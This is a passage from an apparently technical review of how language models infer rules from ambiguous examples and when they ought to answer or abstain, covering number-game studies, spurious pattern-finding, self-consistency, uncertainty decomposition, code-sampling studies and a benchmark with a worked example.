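| Complete, with best-fitting weights | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Uses only the most probable rule | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores set size | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Ignores priors and uses the smallest set that fits | 0.66 | 0.42 |

Averaging over rules matters a lot for matching people but hardly at all for matching o1-mini. The smallest-set version matches o1-mini best, mainly because of the single-example cases, since the smallest range that contains 15 is 15 alone. Given 15, 39 and 35, the same version would presumably choose the range from 15 to 39 and reject 41, which is the opposite of what the three newer models did. It would therefore be rash to say that language models in general jump to broad rules, or to narrow ones.

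Bazigaran and Sohn infer that people average over several hypotheses and o1-mini does not. The inference about people is less secure than it looks, because each human figure pools the answers of at least nine people. If half of them settled on "odd" and half on "teens to thirties", the pooled figure for 41 would be 50% even though each person used only one hypothesis. The o1-mini figures come from ten runs of one model, so they don't combine different people's judgments in this way.

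### Spelling out the candidate rules

Padmanabhan and colleagues asked whether models favour the smallest rule that fits, and do so more strongly as examples accumulate, as the size principle predicts. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on the 146 sets that fitted at least two of their 33 rules. One prompt gave only the task. Another added two solved cases, with answers such as "yes, because the numbers are divisible by 3 and so is 24". A third listed the properties of every number involved. For the examples 64 and 96 and the query 49, it stated that 64 is even, a perfect square, divisible by 4 and 8 and so on, then gave similar lists for 96 and 49.

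When given only the task, the models mostly did no better than answering at random or always saying yes. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples. It was almost perfect when asked directly whether a number was even, prime or a power of 2, so ignorance of arithmetic does not explain its poor results. With the properties listed, GPT-4o closely matched people, and the two solved cases affected it and people similarly. The smaller models were erratic, judging by how often they said yes. People said yes 24% of the time.

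| Model | Task alone | Two solved cases | Properties listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that models can respond to suspicious coincidences once they have access to the candidate rules. But a model could get much the same result by accepting a number only if it has every property the examples share. Since 64 and 96 are both even, divisible by 4 and divisible by 8, this model would accept only multiples of 8, which is also the smallest rule. More examples share fewer properties, so they would often bring this strategy closer to the smallest rule without any reasoning about how the program draws its numbers. The strategy resembles El-Yaniv and Wiener's cautious policy, except that the model rejects numbers on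 which the policy would abstain.

### What a forced yes can hide

These experiments all required a yes or no answer, which can hide uncertainty. A model that assigns 41 a 51% chance of fitting the rule and always chooses the more probable answer will say yes ten times out of ten, just like a model that is certain. The Bayesian model in Padmanabhan and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation, since they recorded a yes whenever its probability reached 0.5, so 0.46 would count as a no and 0.51 as a yes.

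Some of the models' replies expressed uncertainty. Padmanabhan and colleagues searched the output for phrases that meant yes, and checked that the remaining replies contained either a no or something like "impossible to predict". They used only two categories in their analysis, so they seem to have counted the uncertain replies as noes. GPT-3.5's 4% could therefore reflect a good deal of abstention, or none. The prompt that listed properties left no room for abstention because it allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

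Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal uncertainty that a single answer hides, if the model samples its answers instead of always giving the most likely one. This is more informative for sequences that fit several known rules. Across CogGym's items, the models' answers varied less than people's did: Claude Opus showed 10% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and GPT-5.2 72%. Wu and colleagues also asked models to estimate how a group of people would divide among the possible answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on text experiments, the median distance from the real human distribution was 0.11 with these estimates and 0.29 with ten separate answers.

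So Gemini could predict disagreement that its own answers did not show. This does not mean it was unsure, since a model could correctly predict that most people will reject 41 and still be certain that 41 belongs. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) also asked models to predict how people would split in *SimBench*, whose 20 datasets include the number game. They found that training models to follow instructions improved predictions where people largely agreed and worsened them where people were divided. Questions with several plausible rules are likely to divide people, so this training may make models worse at predicting people's answers to them. The result does not show how the training affects a model's own confidence.

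A direct test would offer "the examples do not settle it" as a third answer for 41, but none of these experiments did. The nearest comparison comes from number series that too few rules fit, rather than too many.

### Series with no simple rule

*The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that people tend to suppose more order in the world than they find. The researchers showed models the first five numbers of 724 series. Some series were regular, either arithmetic (adding a fixed amount each time), geometric (multiplying by a fixed amount) or "difference" series (with steps that grow by a fixed amount). Others were regular except for one number that was off by 1. The remaining 200 were random, and half of these only increased.

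In the first prompt, Ishikawa and colleagues asked the model to explain "the regularity" in one sentence, which presupposes that there is one. OpenAI's o3 then judged each explanation, using information about how the series had been generated. For irregular series, it accepted any description that fitted the numbers or a statement that the series was random. A failure on these series therefore means that the model described a pattern that did not fit the numbers. The models did very well on arithmetic and geometric series, and all but GPT-4.1 did well on difference series.

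A second prompt also allowed the model to call the series random if it found no significant regularity. The table gives the failure rate for both prompts.

| Series | GPT-4.1 | o3 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92% → 17% | 48% → 6% | 57% → 3% | 69% → 70% | 100% → 14% |
| Random, increasing | 93% → 54% | 34% → 15% | 44% → 9% | 56% → 60% | 96% → 80% |
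| Arithmetic, one number off | 84% → 59% | 48% → 33% | 43% → 17% | 37% → 46% | 79% → 75% |
| Geometric, one number off | 89% → 75% | 44% → 31% | 74% → 54% | 35% → 33% | 88% → 83% |
| Difference, one number off | 96% → 91% | 36% → 16% | 36% → 14% | 30% → 31% | 93% → 89% |

Most of the patterns that four of the five models invented in fully random series disappeared when the prompt offered another answer, but Gemini's results hardly changed. With that prompt, those four models failed more often on every other kind of series in the table than on fully random series. Llama 3.3, for instance, failed on 14% of fully random series but 80% of increasing ones.

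With the extra sentence, success rates on truly regular series, averaged over the five models, stayed the same or rose slightly. The extra sentence did harm results on nearly regular series, but the table doesn't show this because it counts "random" as a success. Without the extra sentence, o4-mini correctly described 64% of the difference series with one number off and called none of them random. With it, o4-mini correctly described only 27% and called 59% random. A series that follows a rule except for one small slip is hardly random, so much of that apparent improvement looks like over-abstention.

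Any five numbers fit some formula, so "random" can only mean that no reasonably simple rule fits. The models' answers fail however one defines "reasonably simple", because the patterns they described did not reproduce the numbers. Some of o3's and o4-mini's proposals involved atomic numbers, tarot cards or telephone country codes. Picking "odd" for 15, 39 and 35 is a different fault, because that rule does fit the numbers.

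Ishikawa and colleagues point out that o3, as judge, rejected 48 of its own 100 answers on random series. This shows that o3 could often have caught the error by checking its explanation against the five numbers. Ishikawa and colleagues go further and suggest that o3 asserted patterns it could recognise as false, which is a little too strong because the judge knew that the series was random and o3 did not when it answered. They acknowledge that the judge is imperfect, so small differences in the table mean little.

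### Illusory pattern perception

People sometimes see a relationship where the evidence shows none, which psychologists call illusory pattern perception. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and about 100 people on each of three tasks. In the first, the reader sees statements about two groups of animals and picks a teammate from one of them. The larger group has 18 good deeds and 8 bad, and the smaller has 9 good and 4 bad, so the proportion of good deeds is the same in both. The second task has the same design but uses news about two companies, with 16 good items and 8 bad for one and 8 good and 4 bad for the other.

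The third task describes two suggestive coincidences. In one, a colleague and the boss exchange a burst of emails the day before the reader fails to get a promotion. The reader rates to what extent the events may be connected on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain".

| | Chose smaller group | Chose smaller company | Average connection rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
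| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

Mai and colleagues take 50% as the neutral result in the two choice tasks and conclude that the models exaggerate the link between the larger group and good behaviour. The forced choice makes this conclusion hard to judge. A reader who starts by treating every rate of good behaviour as equally likely would, after the statements, expect a rate of 19/28 (67.9%) for the larger group and 10/15 (66.7%) for the smaller. The difference is trivial, but a reader who always picks the group with the higher expected rate will choose the larger group every time. A rate of 12% could therefore reflect either a strong illusion or a consistent choice based on a very small difference.

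One of their control tests partly addresses this. They gave the larger group a slightly lower proportion of good deeds, 16 to 8 against 9 to 4. GPT-4o still chose the smaller group only 22% of the time, and GPT-5.2 only 31%. That looks more like counting good deeds than comparing proportions, but the proportions differ by only about three points, and a reader who distrusts small samples might reasonably choose the larger group too. When the groups were the same size, the models usually preferred the one with the better record.

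The rating task is more informative about abstention, because a model could answer "uncertain" by choosing 4 without breaking the format. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24. Its ratings did change with the evidence, averaging 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection and 6.98 when records proved one. Whether 4 is the correct rating for the original stories is debatable. In the other story, the owners of three competing construction firms stay at the same guesthouse and all three firms then raise their prices sharply, which many people would find suspicious.

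Mai and colleagues excluded replies that made no clear choice, as a forced-choice design requires. They kept all 100 replies on every task for six of the nine models, and excluded between 4 and 10 replies on one task for each of the other three. The instructions for the company and coincidence tasks required an answer, so these counts don't measure how often the models would have abstained if allowed to.

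Mai and colleagues then added a reminder meant to neutralise the illusion, and tested it on three small open models.

| Model | Chose smaller group | Chose smaller company | Average connection rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 17% → 25% | 48% → 50% | 5.94 → 4.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% → 50% | 37% → 52% | 4.14 → 3.44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% → 24% | 66% → 60% | 5.12 → 3.80 |

The choice tasks included a reminder to work out the proportion of good statements, ignore the totals and choose the higher proportion. These steps nearly give the solution, but the proportions were equal and the reminder did not offer the option of reporting a tie. Llama and Gemma still chose the larger group of animals about three times in four.

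For the coincidences, the reminder was to consider other explanations, weigh the evidence on both sides and acknowledge uncertainty. With it, Gemma's rating moved close to 4, and DeepSeek's fell from almost exactly "uncertain" to the unlikely side. Such a fall could come from better weighing of the evidence or from a general tendency to rate any connection as less likely. Giving the same reminder with the stories in which records prove the connection would distinguish the two. A model that weighs evidence well should still rate those connections near 7.

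## What repeated answers reveal: ambiguous number sequences and code

If a model samples its answers, asking the same question repeatedly can reveal rules that a single answer would not. For example, if a model has seen 2→4 and gives ten answers for the input 3, seven of them 6 and three of them 9, the 9s show that it gives some probability to at least one rule besides doubling, such as squaring. But this works only if the model gives the other rules enough probability for their answers to appear, and often it doesn't.

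### Sequences with two continuations

The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is 4x + 3, but with 15 if the rule is (3x) | 3. The bar stands for "bitwise OR", which compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever either has one. The second rule gives 7, 11 and 15 for x = 2, 3 and 4, and 15 again for x = 5, because 15 is 1111 in binary and already has a 1 wherever 3 does.

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, collected ambiguous number sequences. They filled in the constants in eight templates, such as ax + b, with whole numbers from 0 to 4, which produced 197 rules. A program searched for pairs of rules that generate the same first few numbers and then diverge. The prompt listed the templates, so the models had most of the information they needed to notice that a sequence had two continuations.

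Each model gave only the next number of a sequence in one conversation and wrote the rule as a line of Python code in another. Neither task allowed abstention, and the models always gave their most probable answer. Bartsch and colleagues counted the two answers as consistent if the stated rule generated both the sequence and the model's own next number. The first two columns of figures below come from sequences with only one valid continuation.

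| Model | Next number right | Rule right | Consistent on ambiguous sequences | Consistent by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66% | 31% | 67% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 59% | 82% | 15% |

The models answered far more consistently than if they had picked among valid answers at random. Each seems to have had a fairly stable preference for one rule. Telling the models to choose at random when several functions fitted made little difference to their consistency, although random choices in separate conversations should often have differed.

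Bartsch and colleagues checked whether text-davinci-003 gave the other rule any probability. They could not check the other models because OpenAI did not make their probabilities available. They counted a success when the model ranked the other valid continuations above every invalid number. The model succeeded almost always when predicting the next number, but at most 30% of the time when choosing among rules in a multiple-choice question. They conclude that the model gives "non-trivial" probability to alternatives.

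That wording seems too strong. The median log probability was about −13.8 for valid continuations that the model did not choose and −20.7 for invalid ones. If these are natural logarithms, the probabilities are about one in a million and one in a billion. The model ranked the valid continuations it did not choose above the invalid ones, but someone drawing ten or even a thousand answers would probably never see one.

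Asking for the alternatives directly worked better. When asked for every possible answer, up to five, the models listed few invalid ones but found at most 41% of the valid continuations and 49% of the valid rules. Including more worked examples in the prompt raised these figures.

The models judged their own consistency poorly. When shown their own rule and completed sequence and asked whether the two matched, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 answered yes too often, and GPT-4 answered yes far too rarely. Bartsch and colleagues treat this as a failure of self-assessment. But a model can answer the question by applying the rule and comparing the numbers, so the errors may reflect poor arithmetic more than poor self-knowledge.

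### Stated rules and the rules models use

The consistency test works best when the rule a model states is the one it used to answer, but the two don't always match. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) had models sort short strings of words by rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". For the three kinds of rule each model applied best, they then asked it to state the rule. GPT-3 did so correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 72%. After further training, GPT-3 could apply ten kinds of rule with at least 95% accuracy, but it stated none correctly in 200 attempts.

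Liu, Wan and Liu (*Beyond Prediction*, 2026) found a similar gap after taking more care to rule out ambiguity. Each prompt had 100 or 200 examples of items whose attributes were low, medium or high, and the label depended on a combination of some of these attributes. The researchers checked that all the rules in their class that fitted the examples gave the same labels. Four open models, including Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, often labelled new items accurately but stated the rule wrongly, tending to include irrelevant attributes and allow too many values. Telling the models the relevant attributes and values helped considerably, but adding one plausible but unnecessary value could undo much of the gain.

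If a model's next number conflicts with its stated rule, that is therefore weak evidence that it was weighing two rules, because it may have described one rule badly. Agreement is more informative, since it would rarely happen by chance. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a study of text games, also found that models that stated the rules better tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. A model's stated rule can also vary between samples. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), rules resampled from Qwen3-8B matched the original 81.6% of the time.

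### Two sources of variation

When a model's answers do vary, the cause may be doubt about the rule or randomness that would remain if the rule were known. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, separates the two. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has an entropy of 0. Given the examples and a new input,

H(answer) = I(answer; rule) + average H(answer | rule).

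The left side is the total entropy of the answer. The first term on the right is the information the answer carries about the rule, and the second is the average entropy that remains once the rule is fixed.

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to the rules 4x + 3 and (3x) | 3 for the sequence 7, 11, 15. It answers 19 half the time and 15 half the time, so its answers have 1 bit of total uncertainty. Each rule gives exactly one answer, so all of that uncertainty is about which rule applies. Now suppose there is only one rule, which picks 15 or 19 at random with equal probability. The total is still 1 bit, but none of it is about the rule. Repeated answers can't distinguish the two cases because they reveal only the total uncertainty.

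The total also depends on how strongly a model prefers one rule. If it gives one exact rule a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it gives the first rule a probability of 1, the entropy is 0. The examples fit both rules equally well, so the answer is underdetermined even when the model's answers never vary.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove a related limit. For any spread of answers a model might produce, the true distribution could be one that the spread matches exactly or one that it misses badly. So no formula that uses only the spread can distinguish a question with several good answers from one the model doesn't understand. An even split between 15 and 19 is reasonable if both rules are allowed, but it shows that the model is confused if the user has allowed only rules of the form ax + b.

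The names for these parts often cause confusion. Researchers usually call uncertainty "epistemic" if more knowledge would reduce it and "aleatoric" if it comes from chance in the data. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls the part about the rule epistemic. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) uses the same formula but puts the network's weights where Chung and colleagues put the rule, so doubt about which rule the examples follow counts as aleatoric. In Qchohi and Rossi's small network, this supposedly irreducible part fell as the number of examples rose from 1 to 32, as one would expect of doubt about a rule. It helps to check what each formula holds fixed before comparing two results.

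### Fixing the rule inside the network

Chung and colleagues try to estimate the two parts from a model's internal activity. They build on evidence that some attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, hold a summary of the task set by the examples. To find these heads, they shuffle the labels in a prompt, replace one head's output with its average output on correctly labelled prompts, and measure how the probability of the right answer changes. They keep the 20 heads with the largest effect.

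For a new prompt, they add the outputs of those heads and insert the sum about a third of the way through the network, which they treat as fixing the rule. They use the entropy of the resulting answer as their estimate of the second term and subtract it from the total to get the part about the rule.

In the main test, models answered multiple-choice questions about word meanings after seeing examples in which some labels were wrong. More wrong labels should raise the second term. The table gives the rank correlation between the share of wrong labels and each measure, where 1 means they always rise together.

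| Model | Estimated second term | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.167 | 0.177 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.424 | 0.385 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.798 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.751 | 0.737 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.657 | 0.546 |

The method beats total entropy for four of the five models, though usually by a small margin. Another test made the questions stranger by rewording them and adding special characters, which should not affect the second term. Its correlation was closer to zero than total entropy's for all five models, but only slightly for Qwen2.5-7B (0.289 against 0.295).

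These tests omit the case that matters most for abstention, in which two exact rules fit every example but give different answers. In that case, the uncertainty about the rule should be 1 bit and the noise term 0. The method may handle this case poorly because it inserts only one summary instead of averaging over many candidate rules. If that summary blends two rules, the uncertainty will remain after it is inserted, and the method will count it as noise. The models also had to choose one of the options, so the tests don't show whether a better estimate would lead to better abstention.

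### Programs that all behave alike

Several tools for writing code rely on the idea that an unclear request will produce varied programs. They have a model write several programs, run them on the same inputs, and ask the user a question if the outputs differ. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this idea on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They used 378 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, in versions that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

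Variation increased on average. Two programs were 2.79 times as likely to differ on a random test input for underspecified tasks as for the originals, though this figure appears to cover only Claude Sonnet 4.5. But many tasks showed no variation. The table gives the share of tasks on which every program behaved identically, first with ten programs and then with 25.

| Model | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Contradictory |
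|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8% → 52.6% | 66.1% → 59.5% | 64.6% → 61.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.3% → 43.9% | 56.1% → 48.4% | 57.1% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0% → 23.8% | 50.3% → 43.4% | 57.4% → 50.0% |

A tool that compares ten programs and asks a question only when they disagree would have asked nothing on 50.3% to 73.0% of these tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw.

Some of this is a matter of sample size. If a model gives one rule a probability of p and a single rival the rest, the chance that n independent answers all agree is

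pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability of the favoured rule | 5 answers agree | 10 answers agree | 25 answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.2% | almost never |
| 0.7 | 17% | 3% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 7% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a model is evenly divided between answers, ten samples will almost always include more than one of them. If it favors one answer with probability 0.9, all ten samples will be the same about a third of the time. A fully committed model will give the same answer no matter how many samples are drawn.

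The results for 25 programs suggest that Claude was almost fully committed to one reading on most of the tasks that looked uniform after ten programs. If it had given one reading of each ambiguous task a probability of 0.9, only about a fifth of the tasks that looked uniform after ten programs would still have looked uniform after 25. Instead, the share of tasks that looked uniform fell only from 59.8% to 52.6%. Qwen3-32B's share fell from 73.0% to 23.8%, which looks more like a strong but incomplete preference.

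If a model writes ten identical programs for a task, the combined probability of all other behaviours could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Richter and Papadakis calculate that lowering this limit to 1% would take about 300 programs per task and cost over $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are, also affects how often answers repeat. For a choice between two single-word answers, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and the chance of ten identical answers rises from 35% to 88%. A low temperature can therefore make a model look more committed to one answer than its probabilities imply. Richter and Papadakis used a temperature of 0.8.

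### Wrong programs and questions that come too late

Programs that agree with one another do not always do what the user wanted. For example, one of the original MBPP tasks asked for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. The models repeatedly wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number.

Between 23% and 55% of the rewritten MBPP tasks led to ten programs that behaved identically and were all wrong, compared with roughly one in ten of the originals. A program counts as wrong if it behaves differently from what the original description intended. If a rewritten description supports two readings equally well, a model that settles on one will fail about half the time, however well it understands the description. Not all of these failures are therefore evidence of poor understanding, though they would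 still matter to a user.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated a tool that asks clarifying questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several programs. If they behaved differently, it asked a question, received a reply from another model that knew the intended program, and tried again. This raised the success rate on ambiguous tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, still 24.5 percentage points below the rate on the original tasks. The tool returned a wrong program without asking a question on 23.0% of ambiguous tasks and 49.7% of contradictory ones.

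The questions could also miss the main problem, because they were based on differences between the programs the model had already written. If two programs share a misreading and differ only in how they handle empty lists, the tool's question will be about empty lists.

The share of ambiguous tasks with uniformly wrong programs rose from 23.0% to 37.3% after one question, and to 48.7% by the end. This rise is largely a result of the design rather than a sign that asking questions did harm. The conversation stops once the programs agree, so every task the tool fails to solve ends up in the uniformly wrong group.

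### Ambiguous wording and ambiguous examples

The percentages may not carry over to few-shot prompts, where the ambiguity is in the examples rather than in the wording, as it is in the MBPP tasks. Examples can also clarify unclear wording. Richter and Papadakis tested rewritten tasks from another benchmark, HumanEval, whose descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. The share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts fell by 3 to 14 percentage points on HumanEval, compared with 33 to 69 on MBPP. The programs behaved identically on 76% to 90% of the HumanEval tasks, but this may often have been appropriate, because the sample outputs may have determined the answer.

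*Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) gives some evidence that sampling can expose rival rules when a task is defined only by examples. Li and Ellis trained a version of DeepSeekCoder, an open model for code, to infer text-editing programs from input-output pairs. Their system sampled many programs, discarded those that did not reproduce the pairs, and returned one of the rest at random. It solved 82% of the problems, although a correct program was among the samples for 88%. For about 6% of the problems, then, the system had found a correct program but returned a rival that fitted the same examples and failed on new inputs.

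This model almost never wrote a correct program on its first attempt, so its samples varied much more than those of a model that usually gives the same answer. Such a system could abstain whenever the programs that fit the examples gave different outputs for the new input. This approach would apply El-Yaniv and Wiener's cautious policy to a sample of the version space, and it would fail whenever the sample contained only one of the rival rules.

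### When repetition is a useful signal

Earlier work on factual questions had found more favourable results. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM on questions such as where "the new fallout game" takes place, which depends on which game the person means. They prompted the model to restate an ambiguous question clearly before answering. They then drew ten answers at a temperature of 0.5 and used the share that matched the model's most probable answer as a confidence score, so that a system could abstain when the score was low.

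On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, how often the model repeated an answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.731 for the probability the model assigned to its answer. On clear questions, the two measures did about equally well, at 0.830 and 0.843. A system that had to be right on 80% of the questions it answered could answer 26.2% of the AmbigQA questions using repetition, compared with 17.4% using the model's probabilities.

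Cole and colleagues counted an answer as right if it fitted any reading of the question. A model that settled on one Fallout game and named its location correctly ten times out of ten would score well, even if the user meant another game. The researchers also tried to predict whether a question was ambiguous. The best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for labelling every question ambiguous.

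The two studies are therefore compatible. Repeating a question exposes missing knowledge when a model that lacks the answer guesses differently each time, while a model that knows it keeps giving it. Repetition also reveals ambiguity if the model spreads its probability fairly evenly across the possible readings. It misses the ambiguity when the model keeps choosing the same reading, as Claude seems to have done on many MBPP tasks. A system that abstains only when answers vary will catch many gaps in knowledge but will confidently answer ambiguous questions when the model strongly favors one reading.

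More recent results on factual questions fit this explanation. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested how well different measures detect ambiguous AmbigQA questions with Llama-3.1-8B. Measures based on the model's answers and their probabilities scored an AUROC of about 0.54, close to chance, but classifiers trained on its internal activity reached 0.71 and 0.73. The model may encode some information about ambiguity that its answers do not show. On TriviaQA, however, the internal classifiers scored only 0.54 and 0.56, so their advantage may depend on features specific to AmbigQA.

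Tomov and colleagues obtained a less favourable result than Cole and colleagues partly because they used a stricter standard. A model that always answers "Elsa" when asked to name one princess in *Frozen* is right by Cole and colleagues' standard. Tomov and colleagues instead compared the model's spread of answers with a reference spread of 67% Elsa and 33% Anna, based on how often Wikipedia mentions each. They tested whether semantic entropy, which measures variation in the meaning of repeated answers, could predict how far a model was from the reference. On a scale like AUROC's, it scored 0.73 to 0.91 across six models on questions with one answer, but only 0.52 to 0.67 on ambiguous ones. The drop is large, although Wikipedia mentions are a debatable standard for how often a model should say "Anna".

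Comparing different models can catch some errors that repetition misses. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even among the answers on which a single model varied least, different models disagreed more when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This helps only if the models tend to use different rules. In the number game, for example, three models accepted 41 alongside 15, 39 and 35 every time, so comparing them would not have revealed that a range ending at 39 also fits.

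## SILICA: a test in which the correct action can be proved

Whether a model is wrong to accept 41 alongside 15, 39 and 35 depends on which rules it should have considered, and the number game doesn't define that set. SILICA, a benchmark that Xu and Guan released in November 2026, avoids this problem by stating the whole class of rules in the prompt. The rules are small invented languages. A program can go through every rule, keep those that fit the clues and check whether they all give the same answer to the question. This proves whether the model should answer or abstain, by the standard of El-Yaniv and Wiener's cautious policy.

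### A worked example

Each language has eight features, each with two possible values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 languages. Four features concern vocabulary. For example, the nonsense words "helu" and "vuga" mean "fox" and "owl" in some languages and the reverse in others. The other four concern grammar, such as whether a sentence begins with its subject or its verb.

Each prompt also states a condition that exactly half of the languages meet. In the example that Xu and Guan work through, the condition depends on three vocabulary features:

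| Feature | Value 0 | Value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| M | "pudo" is red, "gisu" is blue | "pudo" is blue, "gisu" is red |
| V | "levu" is see, "bati" is help | "levu" is help, "bati" is see |
| D | "kuri" is dog, "reze" is bear | "kuri" is bear, "reze" is dog |

If M = V and an odd number of the three features equal 1, the condition fixes the meaning of "helu". Otherwise it fixes the word order. When M = V, those two features contribute either zero or two 1s, so the total is odd only if D = 1. The condition therefore fixes the meaning of "helu" exactly when M = V and D = 1.

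The prompt then gives three dictionary facts: "pudo" means red, "levu" means see and "reze" means dog, so M = 0, V = 0 and D = 1. The condition reduces the 256 languages to 128, and each fact halves the number again, to 64, 32 and 16. Because M = V and D = 1, the condition ensures that "helu" means fox in all 16 languages. Nothing restricts the word order, so eight languages put the subject first and eight put the verb first.

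Two prompts contain the same condition and the same facts but different questions. The correct reply is "fox" when the question is what "helu" means, but the model should abstain when the question is about the word order.

Changing the facts can reverse this. Xu and Guan ask both questions about four sets of facts, which makes a group of eight prompts. The first row below is their example, and the other rows follow from the same condition. (When the condition fixes "helu", the word means fox if V = 0 and owl if V = 1. When it fixes word order and V = 1, the subject comes first if D = 0 and the verb if D = 1. When V = 0, the verb comes first if M = 0 and the subject if M = 1.)

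| "pudo" | "levu" | "reze" | M, V, D | Meaning of "helu" | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | see | dog | 0, 0, 1 | fox | abstain |
| blue | help | dog | 1, 1, 1 | owl | abstain |
| red | see | bear | 0, 0, 0 | abstain | verb first |
| red | help | bear | 0, 1, 0 | abstain | subject first |

Each question has two cases in which the model should answer, with a different correct answer in each, and two in which it should abstain. A model therefore can't do well by always answering one kind of question or by favouring one answer.

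### Scoring the decision

Answer recall is the share of determined questions that a model answers, whether rightly or wrongly. Abstention recall is the share of underdetermined questions on which it abstains. The false certainty rate is the share of underdetermined questions that it answers anyway. The main measure is

decision signal = answer recall − false certainty rate.

Payload accuracy is the share of correct answers among the determined questions that the model answered. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 determined questions, 60 of them correctly, and also answers 30 of 100 underdetermined ones. Its decision signal is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and its payload accuracy is 60/80, or 75%.

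Balanced decision accuracy is the average of answer recall and abstention recall. A model that always answers scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a model that always abstains does the reverse, so both average 50%. The same is true of any model that answers a fixed share *a* of questions whatever the evidence. If all its replies are valid, its answer recall is *a*, its abstention recall is 1 − *a*, and the average is

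[*a* + (1 − *a*)] / 2 = 1/2.

Its decision signal is *a* − *a* = 0. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) uses the same measure but calls it Youden's J, a name that dates from 1950.

Xu and Guan also report a stricter score that requires the answer itself to be correct. This score can mislead, because a model that answers and abstains at random can raise it by answering less often. If half of its answers to determined questions are right by luck, it scores 1/2 − *a*/4, where *a* is the fraction of questions it answers. That is 25% if it always answers and 50% if it always abstains.

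### Ruling out shortcuts

A model might also make the right decision for a reason unrelated to the version space. Xu and Guan rejected two earlier designs because they allowed this. In the first, a rule that used the question and the amount of evidence, but not the content of the evidence, reached a balanced decision accuracy of 93.05%. The second design removed that shortcut, but every correct decision could be predicted from the number of languages that remained after the clues.

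In the final design, every prompt declares 128 languages and every set of facts leaves 16, so the counts don't indicate whether to answer or abstain. Each set of facts comes with one question to answer and one to abstain on, so any method that ignores the question scores exactly 50%.

Simple classifiers trained on the words or characters of some prompts and tested on others also scored 50%. A classifier given the values of the three known features (M, V and D in the example) and the type of question scored the same. It scored 100% when the researchers also told it which branch of the condition applied, which is reassuring because working out the branch is the task.

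The prompts contain enough information to solve the task. A program that read only their text gave the correct reply to all 12,288 questions in the benchmark.

These checks exclude only the shortcuts that the researchers thought of, but they are still valuable because such shortcuts are easy to miss. Aggarwal compared questions about unpredictable future events with questions that a table of data could answer. In most of the test sets, every question about the future contained the word "will" and no answerable question did. A model could have earned a perfect score on those sets by refusing any question containing "will".

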